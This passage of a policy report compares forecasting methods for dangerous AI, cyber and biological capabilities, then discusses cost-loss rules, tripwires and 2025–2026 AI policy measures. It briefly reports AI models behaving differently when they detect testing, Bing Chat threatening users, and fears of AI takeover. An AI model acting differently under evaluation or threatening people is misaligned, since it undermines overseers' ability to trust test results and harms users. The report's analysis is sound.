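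The same kind of comparison works for other warnings if the preventive measures did not cover everyone. The bioterrorism warning can be checked against countries that spent little on biodefence, and the warning about AI and biology can be checked against the 2025 trial of unfiltered models. Prevention does not seem to be the main reason that either warning failed to come true on time. Quantum computers have no such comparison yet.

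### Reading a new claim

A new claim is more likely to come true on time or early if the whole task happens on a computer. Many claims mix software with physical work and need a separate date for each part. For example, "AI will help people make biological weapons" covers both advice, which has improved faster than experts forecast, and laboratory work, which has not.

A measured trend is better evidence than an analogy, but only if the trend is in the capability being forecast. The analogy of a "cyber Pearl Harbor" contained no information about timing. The price of DNA did fall, but it didn't measure amateurs' skill. The length of hacking tasks that AI can complete is a much closer measure of the ability people fear.

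The number of steps matters less when it is easy to try again after a failure. If an AI system has a 20% chance of getting past an obstacle on each independent attempt, it has an 89% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. On an undefended network those ten attempts might take an afternoon, while a beginner in a laboratory could lose weeks to each failure. Human defenders make failure more serious for hackers too, since a failed attempt can give the attacker away.

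Warnings about states and amateurs also need different evidence. The main doubt about amateurs is usually their ability, so a fair test with beginners is better evidence than a demonstration by specialists. A state can hire the specialists and fund years of failed attempts, as the Soviet Union did with anthrax. The doubt about a state is mostly about its intent, which can change in a week, so a long period without an attack is much weaker evidence of what a government will do in a war.

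## Which forecasting methods have proved accurate

Most of the warnings in the eight cases came from specialists who relied on their own judgement. Researchers have spent about forty years comparing such judgement with other methods, including trained teams, betting markets and simple arithmetic. Nearly all their tests concern politics and economics, or events no more than a year or two away, so the results are only a rough guide to forecasts of dangerous technology five years ahead.

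### Experts on their own

Harford (2026) writes in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* that the psychologist Philip Tetlock began to wonder what "expert" meant in the 1980s, when he noticed that highly respected analysts disagreed about how the Cold War was going. From 1984 to 2003, Tetlock collected about 28,000 forecasts from 284 people who commented or advised on politics and economics for a living. They usually had to assign probabilities totalling 100% to three outcomes, such as a country's economic growth speeding up, slowing down or staying about the same.

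In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), Tetlock reported that the experts were, on average, roughly as accurate as someone who gave all three outcomes the same probability. About 15% of the events they called impossible happened, and about a quarter of those they called certain did not. They were hardly more accurate in their own specialities than outside them, and less accurate than simple rules, such as assuming that recent change would continue.

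Experts who drew on many ideas made more accurate forecasts than those who explained everything with one big theory, and the experts whom journalists consulted most tended to be less accurate. This is a bad sign for the reliability of public warnings, because confident experts with one big theory make persuasive witnesses at hearings.

But Tetlock's experts had little practice in stating probabilities and got little feedback, so we can't tell from his study how well they could have learned to forecast.

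### Trained teams

IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, ran a tournament that tested whether people could learn to forecast more accurately. For four years from 2011, competing research teams forecast events such as elections and border clashes, mostly less than a year ahead. Tetlock and the psychologist Barbara Mellers led the winning team. *Asking Better Questions* (2023) reports that over 25,000 forecasters took part in the tournament.

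Tetlock and Mellers randomly assigned some volunteers to get less than an hour of training in how to use base rates and avoid common errors, and some to work in teams instead of alone. Training and teamwork each improved accuracy by roughly a tenth. Each year they also put the most accurate 2% of forecasters together in elite teams. Most of these "superforecasters" stayed near the top the next year, which would not have happened if they had only been lucky.

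Combining forecasts helped too. According to *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* (2024), superforecasters' combined forecasts had a Brier score, where lower is more accurate, of 0.146. This was a quarter lower than the 0.195 for everyone else's combined forecasts.

The winning team of volunteers also beat intelligence analysts who had access to classified information. The comparison may overstate the volunteers' skill, because Tetlock and Mellers combined their team's forecasts with a specially tuned formula, while the analysts traded on an internal prediction market.

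The main weakness of this evidence is that the tournament's organisers wrote clear questions with close deadlines. Forecasters did not have to decide what "advanced" or "widespread harm" meant. A superforecaster asked about a vague warning would first have to turn it into several precise questions, a skill the tournament did not test.

### Prediction markets

In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay $1 if an event happens. If a contract costs 60 cents, the traders as a group think the chance is roughly 60%, and anyone who knows better can profit by correcting the price.

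The best comparison comes from the same IARPA tournament, where Pavel Atanasov and colleagues (2017) randomly assigned forecasters either to trade on a prediction market or to state probabilities directly. The market was more accurate than the simple average of the stated probabilities. But it was less accurate than an average that gave more weight to recent forecasts and to people with good records, and corrected for excessive caution.

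Markets may also be only slightly more accurate than simple statistical models. Scott Alexander's Astral Codex Ten post *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* discusses a 2010 study in which markets beat simple models of sports results and film revenues by only 3–6%. Alexander argues that sports are unusually hard to predict because leagues try to keep teams evenly matched. By his rough figures, the sports markets beat a 50% guess by 0.04 Brier points, compared with 0.13 for professional forecasters on Metaculus, who mostly answer questions about world events.

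Markets are less suited to rare and distant events. Suppose a disaster has a 1% chance of happening within five years, but a contract that pays $1 if it happens costs 3 cents. A trader who bets against the disaster puts up 97 cents and can expect to gain 2 cents, a return of about 2% over five years. A savings account that pays 4% a year would return 22%. Unless the market pays interest, few traders will bother to correct the price, so it will stay at three times the true risk. A market on human extinction has the further problem that nobody who bet on extinction could collect.

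### Weighting experts by test questions

Roger Cooke, a mathematician, developed a way to identify which experts deserve the most weight. Each expert answers the main questions and about ten test questions whose answers the organisers know or will soon learn. For each question, the expert gives a best estimate and a range that should contain the true value 90% of the time. Good experts' ranges miss about one answer in ten and are narrow enough to be useful. The organisers give these experts the most weight and may ignore anyone whose ranges miss half the answers.

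Abigail Colson and Cooke (2017) tested the method, which Cooke invented, on 33 professional studies. They weighted the experts by their answers to most of the test questions, then checked how well the weighted group answered the rest. On a measure that combined accuracy and precision, the weighted group beat a simple average in 26 of the 33 studies. If weighting made no difference, it would do that well about one time in a thousand. The benefit came from narrower ranges, and on accuracy alone the simple average did slightly better.

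The test questions have to resemble the real one, which is difficult for a capability that nobody has had. An expert who knows how fast a virus grows in a dish might not be able to predict when a terrorist will learn to grow it. Even so, test questions would have helped readers of Lugar's survey tell whether the experts who answered 97% knew something or were just bad with probabilities.

### Extending a curve

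In principle, trend extrapolation requires no experts. A forecaster measures something over several years, fits a line and extends it. When a quantity grows by a constant percentage, forecasters usually plot its logarithm, which turns the curve into a straight line.

Studies of old technology forecasts mostly favour those based on numerical trends. In a comparison of eight forecasting methods led by Carie Mullins (2012) at the Tauri Group, a consulting firm, these forecasts came true most often. Six methods clearly beat a guess made with minimal information. The other two, describing trends in words and writing scenarios, did not. Mullins also found that events came earlier than forecast more often than they came later.

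Shannon Fye and colleagues (2013) tested nine features of technology forecasts and found that only the method and the time horizon clearly affected accuracy. Numerical methods best predicted when something would happen, while experts best predicted whether it would happen. These results suggest that a biologist is the better person to ask whether a technique can work, but that a statistician should estimate when it will be cheap.

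Two reviews of past predictions found that forecasts about computing have been more accurate than forecasts about physical technology. Richard Albright (2002) reviewed 100 innovations that the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener had expected by 2000. Judges considered about 80% of the forecasts on computers and communications correct, but fewer than half in every other field. Alexander Kott and Philip Perconti (2018), of the US Army's research laboratory, had experts grade forecasts made in the 1990s about the military technology of 2020. Accuracy was high overall, and much higher for information technology than for technology with physical effects.

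Such hit rates depend heavily on who grades the forecasts. The inventor Ray Kurzweil rated 86% of his predictions for 2009 as correct or essentially correct. When the researcher Stuart Armstrong asked volunteers to grade a sample, fewer than half of their ratings were "true" or "weakly true". Fye and colleagues had to interpret many forecasts before they could grade them, especially those in government documents. Luke Muehlhauser reviewed this research in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (2019) and complained that old forecasts rarely include probabilities and that nobody knows how hard they were to get right. Difficulty matters because a forecaster can reach an 80% hit rate by making easy predictions.

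Choosing the right curve is also difficult. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, explains why his forecasts underestimated AI progress. Progress sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 he couldn't tell whether that would last, so he often forecast progress halfway between the old trend and the new one, but the faster trend continued. He also read test scores on the wrong scale. A rise from 2% to 4% is a doubling, so the next equal step is to 8%, not 6%.

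Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, makes the opposite complaint. He took estimates, based on test results, of how long a task AI could complete 80% of the time, and compared them with data on how AI performs inside OpenAI and Google. The estimates were 33 times too high for OpenAI's work and 41 times too high for Google's. Todd and Naam can both be right, because Todd was mostly forecasting test scores and Naam was looking at messy real work. People made the same mistake with the price of DNA when they treated it as a measure of practical progress.

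### The 2022 tournament

The most relevant test is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, because it concerned dangerous technologies and included 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. From June to October 2022, they answered questions about AI, biological weapons, nuclear weapons and climate, first alone and then in teams. The organisers rewarded them for accuracy and for explanations that helped others forecast better.

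By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. In *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the Forecasting Research Institute, which organised the tournament, reports that experts working in their own fields and superforecasters were almost equally accurate. The best and worst groups were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Knowledge still mattered, since a sample of educated members of the public did far worse than the experts and superforecasters, at about the third percentile of the tournament's forecasters.

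Individual forecasters were no more accurate than two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. Many of the questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that changed slowly, so a forecast of "no change" was hard to beat. Officials often face questions of this kind, and they should ask an expert who predicts a large departure from the trend to explain why.

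Progress in AI was a different matter. The table shows the probability that each group gave to what AI achieved.

| Test | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (school competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU (multiple-choice questions on many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

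On the Olympiad question, the superforecasters' Brier score was 0.95 and the experts' was 0.84, both very poor on a scale where lower is better. Always predicting "no change" would have done just as badly. The habits that usually make superforecasters accurate, such as starting from the base rate and distrusting dramatic change, probably hurt them here.

Group medians did better than individuals by about one standard deviation. The reason is partly arithmetic, which is easier to show with an average. Suppose three people give an event chances of 10%, 30% and 80%, and it doesn't happen. Their Brier scores (lower is better) are 0.01, 0.09 and 0.64, which average 0.25. Their average forecast is 40%, which scores 0.16. If the event does happen, their scores average 0.45 and the average forecast scores 0.36. The average forecast scores better by the same amount either way, because individual errors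 in opposite directions partly cancel out. A median usually gives a similar benefit and is less sensitive to one extreme answer.

There was weak evidence that the median forecasts beat the "no change" rule, and none that they beat extrapolating the trend. Asking more people doesn't correct an error that nearly all of them share, such as expecting AI to progress too slowly.

The tournament was also meant to show whose views on the long-run risks deserved more trust. The median expert put the chance of human extinction from any cause by 2100 at 6%, and the median superforecaster put it at 1%. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, found that four months of discussion barely changed either group's views, even though participants had incentives to share their best arguments. Accuracy on the 38 questions did not show which group to trust,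 because it had almost no correlation with beliefs about any of the long-term risks.

More questions will have answers in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have said by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts gave it 9%.

### Months, years and rare events

Forecasting skill extends to questions more than a few weeks ahead. In *Superforecasting* (2015), Tetlock and Dan Gardner report that superforecasters looking 300 days ahead were more accurate than ordinary forecasters looking 100 days ahead. But they also report that the accuracy of the experts in Tetlock's first study fell towards chance on questions about five years ahead.

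Longer forecasts are less reliable partly because small errors in the estimated growth rate compound. AISI has estimated that AI hacking ability was doubling every 8 months and, in a separate estimate, every 4.7 months. Over six months, these rates imply growth of 1.7 times and 2.4 times, so a forecast using the wrong one will still look reasonable. Over five years, they imply growth of about 180 times and 7,000 times.

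Short-range forecasters also get more practice. Someone who forecasts events three months away can learn from dozens of results a year, while someone who forecasts five years ahead may wait most of a career for the same feedback. By then, both the technology and the kinds of questions asked about it will have changed.

Forecasters' accuracy is even harder to judge when the events are rare. The biosecurity experts cited in an earlier section put the yearly chance of a large human-caused epidemic at 0.3%, or 1.5% if AI could match top virologists on a test. Twenty years without such an epidemic would be only weak evidence for the lower figure, because that outcome is less than 1.3 times as likely at 0.3% a year as at 1.5%. If the true chance were 1.5%, a forecaster who said 0.3% every year would score worse than one who said 1.5% by an average of only about 0.0001 Brier points. A government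 could therefore rely on a forecaster who had an excellent score but put the risk of catastrophe at a fifth of its true level.

There is some evidence of skill in long-range forecasts. Tetlock and colleagues (2023) scored forecasts, made in 1988 and 1997, of events up to 25 years away. Specialists beat generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not at predicting which borders would change. Nuclear programmes take many years and leave signs specialists can recognise, while borders often change suddenly, as they did when the Soviet Union collapsed. By this logic, we should trust a five-year forecast more if the capability, such as quantum computing, needs large, visible facilities than if someone could develop it privately on rented computers.

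### Panels on AI

In spring 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked its standing panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public when AI would be able to complete, with 80% reliability, software tasks that take a human expert eight hours. The median expert gave an even chance of this happening by 2030, the median superforecaster by 2028 and the median member of the public by 2037.

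It also asked about artificial general intelligence, defined as affordable AI that outperforms nine in ten professionals at nearly all desk work. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that it existed and, if they did, a 25% chance that they would agree by 2039 and a 50% chance by 2050. Together these answers imply about a 20% chance by 2039, whereas the AI Futures Project gave 35–65% for something similar before 2028. The definitions differ somewhat, but not enough to explain that gap.

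The panel's record so far suggests that its dates are too late. Todd, a panel member who was more optimistic than most of the others, expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026. AI reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Superforecasters expected the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic to be $90 billion by the end of 2026, but it had passed $100 billion by July.

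Todd concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated AI most, experts did somewhat better, and only company leaders were too optimistic, though only slightly. This is almost the reverse of what the IARPA results suggest. But Todd was not a neutral judge, because he had argued in 2025 that human-level AI had a significant chance of arriving by 2030. He also notes that most forecasters, including him, correctly expected no large effect on employment or economic output by now.

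### AI systems as forecasters

AI can also make forecasts, and it has improved quickly. In November 2025, *AIA Forecaster* (2025) presented an AI system whose accuracy was statistically indistinguishable from that of superforecasters. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), a review of research by Metaculus, questioned the comparison because it used questions that already had answers, which an AI system could find by searching the web. The system's developers had tried to prevent such leaks and found them in only 1.65% of search results, but their live test, which used questions that did not yet have answers, had just 64 questions.

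The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported in July 2026 that several AI systems had caught up with superforecasters on its benchmark, which uses questions about future events. Survey forecasts published that February now look late. According to Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026), the median superforecaster had predicted that AI would beat the superforecasters' score by 2028, and the median expert had said 2030.

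Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions, disputes the claim of parity. In *Not So Fast*, it points out that the human forecasts date from 2024, when the superforecasters worked mostly alone and rarely updated their answers. The institute uses a statistical adjustment to compare them with newer AI systems' forecasts on different questions, and it admits that this adjustment becomes less reliable over time. Good Judgment also suspects that AI systems copy market prices, since one older model's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with the prices it was given. The pseudonymous Dominus (2026), in *The copier line*, tested that idea on the benchmark's market questions and found that none of its 527 forecasters, human or AI, had reliably beaten the market price.

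Metaculus avoids the problem of old human forecasts by having ten professionals compete with AI systems each season. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, Wilson (2026) reports that a team of the ten best AI systems trailed the professionals by 20 points a question in spring 2025 but by only 0.26 in summer 2026, a gap far too small to show who was better. A team of all 274 AI systems trailed by 12 points, so adding weak forecasters to a group can make it less accurate. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) reports that AI systems held five of the top ten places in another Metaculus contest in August. He works with a company that makes such systems, but a year earlier he had written that they could not compete with the best human forecasters.

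These results do not yet show that AI can reliably judge warnings about dangerous capabilities. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) describes a test from about a year earlier in which AI did much worse on conditional questions, such as what will happen if a government passes a law. Many warnings are conditional, including Amodei's and the Graham-Talent commission's. AI forecasters, like human ones, also tend to underestimate AI. According to Alexander, the best human and AI forecasters in summer 2026 gave a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Problem, one of a short list of famous mathematical problems, by the end of the year. Todd notes that OpenAI published an AI solution to one of them that September.

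### Combining the methods

Metaculus's review found that the makers of the best AI forecasting systems combine several forecasts, correct them for past errors and calculate base rates explicitly. Of the top 15 in one contest, 40% reported calculating base rates rigorously, compared with 7% of the bottom half of the prizewinners. The same methods also work for people forecasting by hand.

One example is the forecast from the start of the report that, by the end of 2031, a criminal group without state backing will use a remote computer attack to cut power to at least a million people for at least a day. The trend and expert figures below are invented.

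**Base rate.** No such attack is publicly known in the 35 years since Schwartau's warning. A rate of zero would be too confident, so a common rule, due to the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, adds two imaginary years, one with an attack and one without. After n quiet years, it gives this chance of at least one attack in the next m years:

m ÷ (n + m + 1) = 5 ÷ (35 + 5 + 1) ≈ 12%

Suppose the trend in AI hacking ability implies an 80% chance that some gang will have tools good enough to cause a blackout by 2031. The trend can't be used to estimate whether the gang would attempt one or succeed. If there is a 30% chance that a gang with such tools would try to cause a blackout rather than extort money, and a 25% chance that the attempt would keep the power off for a day, the overall chance of a day-long blackout is 0.8 × 0.3 × 0.25 = 6%.

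The expert panel's median forecast is 30%. But on earlier questions of this kind, events these experts gave a 30% chance happened only 15% of the time, so we use 15%.

The average of 12%, 6% and 15% is 11%, or about 2.3% a year. Equal weights are reasonable when nothing shows that one method is better. The experts also know about the quiet years and the trend, so the three figures are not independent evidence.

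The answer depends on debatable choices. Counting quiet years only from the end of 2015, when hackers first blacked out part of Ukraine, raises the base rate to 29% and the average to 17%. Keeping the base rate at 12% but using the experts' 30% without adjusting it gives an average of 16%. An official could reasonably plan for a chance of between 10% and 20%, and should be suspicious of anyone who says 1% or 70% without explaining which of these figures is wrong.

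We can also use the calculation to update the forecast when news arrives. Suppose a university team proves on a test network that attackers could keep the power off for much longer than engineers had thought, and we raise the chance for that step from 25% to 50%. The trend estimate rises from 6% to 12%, but the average rises only from 11% to 13%, because the experiment is not evidence about whether a gang would want to cause such an outage.

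## How policy can act when the date is unknown

The worked example put the chance of a criminal blackout by 2031 at roughly 10–20%, but an official still has to decide how much to spend on preventing one. Weather forecasters have a simple rule for such decisions that uses a probability rather than a date.

### The cost-loss rule

Suppose a precaution costs C and would avert a loss of L. On average, it is worth taking if the probability of the event, p, is high enough:

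p > C ÷ L

Roulston and Smith, in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited*, apply the rule to Aesop's fable. If six villagers each give up an hour's work worth $10 to run to the hillside, responding costs $60. A wolf would kill three sheep worth $200 each, a loss of $600. In the fable the villagers gave up after two or three false alarms, but under the rule they should respond whenever the chance of a wolf is above 10%, even though up to nine in ten alarms could then be false.

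A government can use the same arithmetic. A hypothetical biodefence programme costs $1 billion a year and would halve the damage from an epidemic that would otherwise cost $500 billion. It would avert $250 billion in damage, so it pays for itself if the yearly chance of the epidemic is above 1 ÷ 250, or 0.4%.

Biosecurity experts' estimates of the yearly chance of a large human-caused epidemic fall on both sides of that threshold. At their baseline estimate of 0.3%, the programme would save an average of $750 million a year, less than it costs. At 1.5%, their estimate if AI matched top virologists on a test, it would save an average of $3.75 billion a year.

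Fortunately, the official doesn't have to know which figure is right. The rule needs only an average of the two estimates, weighted by how likely each is to be right. Equal weights give 0.9%, well above the line. The programme breaks even if the higher figure has just a one-in-twelve chance of being right:

(11/12 × 0.3%) + (1/12 × 1.5%) = 0.4%

Many warnings can't be used in this way. *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) reports a September 2026 survey of more than 100 national security experts, in which 70% thought that AI meaningfully increases the risk of someone developing a biological weapon, or will within two to three years. Like the 61% in Pew's canvassing, that is a share of people, not a probability. "Meaningfully" could describe a rise from 0.3% to 0.35%, which would not justify the programme, or a rise to 1.5%, which would.

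### What the rule leaves out

Many precautions take years to build, so the risk that matters is the risk after they are ready. Suppose the yearly chance of an epidemic is 0.1% now and doubles every year, and a programme to prepare for one takes four years to set up. An official who waits until the chance reaches 0.4% will start in two years and finish in six, when the chance is 6.4%. Mosca's rule for changing encryption allows for the same kind of delay.

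**Irreversible harm.** The cost-loss rule works on average, over many decisions. Palmer and Richardson, in *Decisions, decisions…!*, suggest that users of weather forecasts check after a season whether the forecasts helped them. Policymakers can't learn from repeated engineered pandemics in the same way. Lecture notes from the University of Utah's *Meteorology 5540* warn that a small chance of catastrophe may not justify action under the rule, even though the catastrophe could ruin a client who relied on it. If only one of two opposite mistakes can be undone, it makes sense to risk that one. For an AI company, that means risking a release that is a month late, because the company cannot recall a model that people have already downloaded.

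**Risk aversion.** A homeowner with a 0.2% yearly chance of losing a $300,000 house has an expected loss of $600 a year, but may sensibly pay $900 for insurance. A government could fund the biodefence programme at a yearly chance of 0.3% for the same reason. But this argument has no natural limit. If an advocate imagines a loss of $500 trillion, the programme breaks even at a yearly chance of 0.0004%, and no forecaster can tell whether the true chance is above or below that.

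People stop responding to warnings after repeated false alarms. Roulston and Smith modelled this by assuming that the percentage of people who comply equals the probability above which the service warns, so a service that warns whenever the chance is above 30% gets 30% of people to comply. If all forecast probabilities are equally common and the precaution is very cheap, the service does best by warning only above 58%. Britain's severe weather service used 60% for its early warnings at the time.

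That approach doesn't work well for rare disasters, because forecasts for them almost never reach 58%. In the model, a higher threshold reduces total costs by less than 5% when high forecasts are rare and people are very intolerant of false alarms. Officials would do better to publish the probability and explain in advance that probably nothing will happen. If the chance of an epidemic is 1.5% a year, there is an 86% chance of ten years without one, so even a programme well worth funding would probably look like a waste for a decade.

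### Measures that help under many forecasts

Some measures are worth taking whether a capability arrives in 2027, in 2040 or never. Fixing software flaws faster is one, because it protects against ordinary criminals as well as AI. IAPS cites a survey in which only 15% of organisations with industrial control systems installed security fixes at least once a month. Nearly half blamed a lack of staff or expertise, and nearly half worried about stopping their equipment. IAPS recommends paying people to find and fix flaws in open-source software, which volunteers often maintain, and making federal contractors meet higher security standards.

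Resilience also helps under many forecasts. It means reducing the damage from an attack rather than the chance of one, for example by training staff to run a water plant by hand. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), which more than 100 experts helped produce, recommends no specific policies but describes resilience as one layer of defence among several. If three independent layers each stop 70% of attacks, 2.7% get through. As in the dispute over Fouchier's laboratory, this calculation is much too optimistic if the layers can fail together.

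The main weakness of such measures is that almost any spending can be described as useful under many forecasts. Some of it can do harm, as Leitenberg feared American biodefence spending might. Resilience also offers little protection against a disaster from which nobody recovers, such as the AI takeover that Christiano fears.

### Tripwires

A tripwire is a measurable result that triggers a protective measure, with both agreed in advance. AI companies call such agreements "if-then commitments". For example, a company might promise to restrict access to a model if the model helps beginners make a harmless virus in a laboratory trial, regardless of when that happens.

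A safeguard timed to the median forecast would have come at least five years late, while a tripwire based on the virology test would have triggered on time. But if the tripwire was meant to detect practical help for beginners in the laboratory, it would have raised a false alarm.

Policymakers can set a tripwire without knowing the date, but they have to estimate how fast the capability is growing. If a safeguard takes a year to prepare, the tripwire has to trigger at least a year before the capability becomes dangerous. At AISI's slower estimate, AI hacking ability would grow 2.8-fold in that year, so the tripwire would have to be set at about a third of the dangerous level. At the faster estimate, it would grow almost sixfold, so the tripwire would have to be set at about a sixth.

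They can also fail because the test is bad. Test results before release do not reliably predict how dangerous a model will be in real use, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and behave differently. One answer is to add safeguards when tests cannot rule out a danger. Several companies did this in 2025 for new models because their tests could not rule out meaningful help for beginners with biological weapons.

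Other tripwires have not been put into practice. OpenAI proposed a federal oversight system in 2026, but the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticised it for describing how federal law would override state law in far more detail than the thresholds, the measurement methods or the bodies that would assess models. Without those details, nobody can tell whether a model has triggered a tripwire.

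### Buying information

The biodefence example also shows what better information is worth. Suppose the official thinks 0.3% and 1.5% are equally likely to be right and therefore buys the programme. If the true figure is 0.3%, the programme loses $250 million a year. A study that settled the question would have a 50% chance of preventing that loss, so it would be worth up to $125 million for each year of the programme. No real study could settle it, but the laboratory trial with 153 beginners cost only $1.9 million.

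Companies have much of the relevant information and good reasons to keep it to themselves. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) says that Microsoft never published a report explaining why its Bing Chat threatened some users in 2023. It also quotes legal advice that warns companies against writing down dangers in their products, because a court might later see the documents. Compulsory incident reports and outside tests help people outside the companies get this information.

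Gathering more information can also go wrong. A team that searches for dangerous behaviour and finds none may have had too little time or access. Further studies can also replace a decision, unless officials say beforehand which result would change the policy.

### Rules that expire

A temporary rule, such as the US pause on funding gain-of-function research, lets a government act on weak evidence without committing itself for decades.

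A rule's expiry date is a forecast of when better evidence will be available. If the forecast is wrong, legislators may be too busy to renew a rule that is still useful, or they may renew a useless one because that is easier than debating it. In April 2026, IAPS was urging Congress to renew a 2015 law on sharing cyber threat information, which was due to expire that September.

A temporary rule can also restrict regulation. A draft bill in Hyperdimensional's *Be It Enacted* would stop American states from passing several kinds of AI law during a three-year "learning period". Three years is a short wait in most areas of law but a very long one for AI, because AI hacking ability would grow about 200-fold in that time at the faster of AISI's two rates.

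### Evidence first or precaution first?

Almost everyone in this debate wants better evidence. They disagree about how far governments should restrict AI before they have it.

*Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy* (Bommasani, Arora and colleagues, 2025) argues that policy should both rely on evidence and help produce it. In a 2024 article, Bommasani and many of the same colleagues wrote that before governments adopt "highly committal policy", the risks should meet "a high evidentiary standard". Arvind Narayanan, who contributed to both articles, goes further in *AI Snake Oil*, a 2024 book with Sayash Kapoor. They call estimates of the probability of a disaster from human-level AI meaningless, because there is no past data to calibrate them. They think governments should avoid acting on such speculative numbers.

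The history of these warnings gives some support to people who oppose early restrictions. If governments had closed community biology labs in 2008 over warnings that amateurs would soon be making viruses, they would have stopped a lot of harmless learning and probably prevented no attacks.

Casper and colleagues reply that waiting for proof favours whoever controls the evidence. Tobacco and fossil fuel companies delayed regulation for years by calling for more research. S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco, later called a demand for scientific proof "always a formula for inaction and delay". Some harms also occur without early evidence. The space shuttle *Challenger* had flown nine successful missions before it broke apart in 1986.

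Casper and colleagues propose treating substantive rules, which limit what a developer may do, differently from process rules, which govern how the developer does it. In food regulation, a ban on an ingredient is a substantive rule and a requirement for nutrition labels is a process rule. They accept that ignorance can be a reason to delay a ban, but they think it is a reason to pass reporting rules sooner. They list 15 process rules and similar measures, including registration of powerful models, outside risk assessments and protection for whistleblowers. By their count in February 2025, the European Union had fully adopted nine and the United States one.

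Defenders of the evidence-first view make a good point that substantive rules written too early may target the wrong danger and be hard to remove. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evidence dilemma" between this risk and that of leaving people exposed while waiting for conclusive data. Bommasani and colleagues say that disagreement among experts should prompt governments to produce evidence faster, and Stanford HAI's *Top Scholars Call for Evidence-Based Approach to AI Policy* adds that governments can help scientists reach a consensus, including on what remains uncertain.

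Process rules have drawbacks too, such as paperwork and the chance that they lead to heavier regulation. Casper and colleagues answer that leading companies have already promised to do the most burdensome parts, and that if lawmakers go further because of the reports, evidence-based policy is working as intended.

Narayanan and Kapoor are right that nobody can calibrate a probability for an unprecedented disaster. But a government's spending decisions imply a probability even if it refuses to name one. If it rejects the $1 billion biodefence programme as too expensive, it is acting as though the yearly chance of an epidemic were below 0.4%.

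The tobacco comparison also has a weakness, because by 1965 researchers had strong evidence that smoking was killing people, whereas the worst AI disasters are still forecasts. The comparison is a good reason to distrust a company that asks for more research, but it doesn't show that the danger from AI is real.

The two sides therefore nearly agree on reporting rules but strongly disagree on bans, licences and pauses. A sensible compromise is to demand stronger evidence for measures that are more burdensome or harder to reverse. A government could require incident reports based on a plausible worry, but would need much stronger evidence to stop a whole line of research.

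### The measures of 2025 and 2026

Most of the recent AI policy measures don't depend on a forecast of when a dangerous capability will arrive, though some depend on how fast AI is improving.

| Measure | What sets it off | Does it depend on a forecast date? |
|---|---|---|
| Company safety frameworks | Test results | No, but the thresholds depend on the speed of progress |
| Restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview | Measured hacking ability | Partly, because it helps only until rivals catch up |
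| California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act | A developer's size, and incidents | No |
| US pre-release access | A new leading model | No |
| Waiting periods before AI improves AI | A much more capable model | No, but their length depends on the speed of progress |

**Company frameworks.** Twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, and several include tripwires. Most of the commitments are voluntary, and outsiders have no established way to check a developer's decision that a risk is acceptable. A company that falls behind its rivals also has a reason to raise its own threshold.

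Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 because of what it could already do, so the decision needed no forecast. Estimating how much time the restriction would give defenders did require one. IAPS expected Chinese models to match Mythos Preview by November 2026 or sooner, which would give defenders about seven months. In most industrial sectors, where organisations install fixes quarterly or less often, that is enough time for about two rounds of updates. The actual head start was shorter, because by June OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had matched Mythos Preview's first results on a simulated company network.

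The choice of who got access mattered too. IAPS found that the programme seemed to leave out major makers of industrial control equipment, such as Siemens and Schneider Electric, whose products run power grids and water plants. Giving defenders access first was reasonable even if it was also good publicity. Some sceptics saw the whole episode as marketing, according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*.

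California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Both require large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) reports that developers must disclose critical safety incidents within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York. These are process rules of the kind that Casper and colleagues wanted, and they would be useful even if every current forecast were wrong.

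Transparency laws were also meant as a first stage. Amodei writes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that Anthropic supported them because nobody yet knew what form the risks would take, and a detailed law might have missed the worst ones. By June 2026 he thought Mythos Preview had settled the matter, and he called for mandatory outside testing and for the government to have the power to block dangerous models. Mythos Preview served as a kind of tripwire, but nobody had agreed beforehand that such a model would trigger binding rules, so opponents had made no commitment to accept them.

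The lawmakers who led the California, New York and Illinois AI laws also want to go further than those laws. In Senator Gounardes' *Lawmakers Behind Strictest US AI Laws Urge Tech Companies to Slow Down*, they say coordinated efforts to slow development are probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe.

A June 2026 executive order called for a voluntary framework to give the US government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. Thirty days is enough to run existing tests but not to create new ones. The trial with beginners lasted eight weeks, and AISI took five months to build its hardest simulated network.

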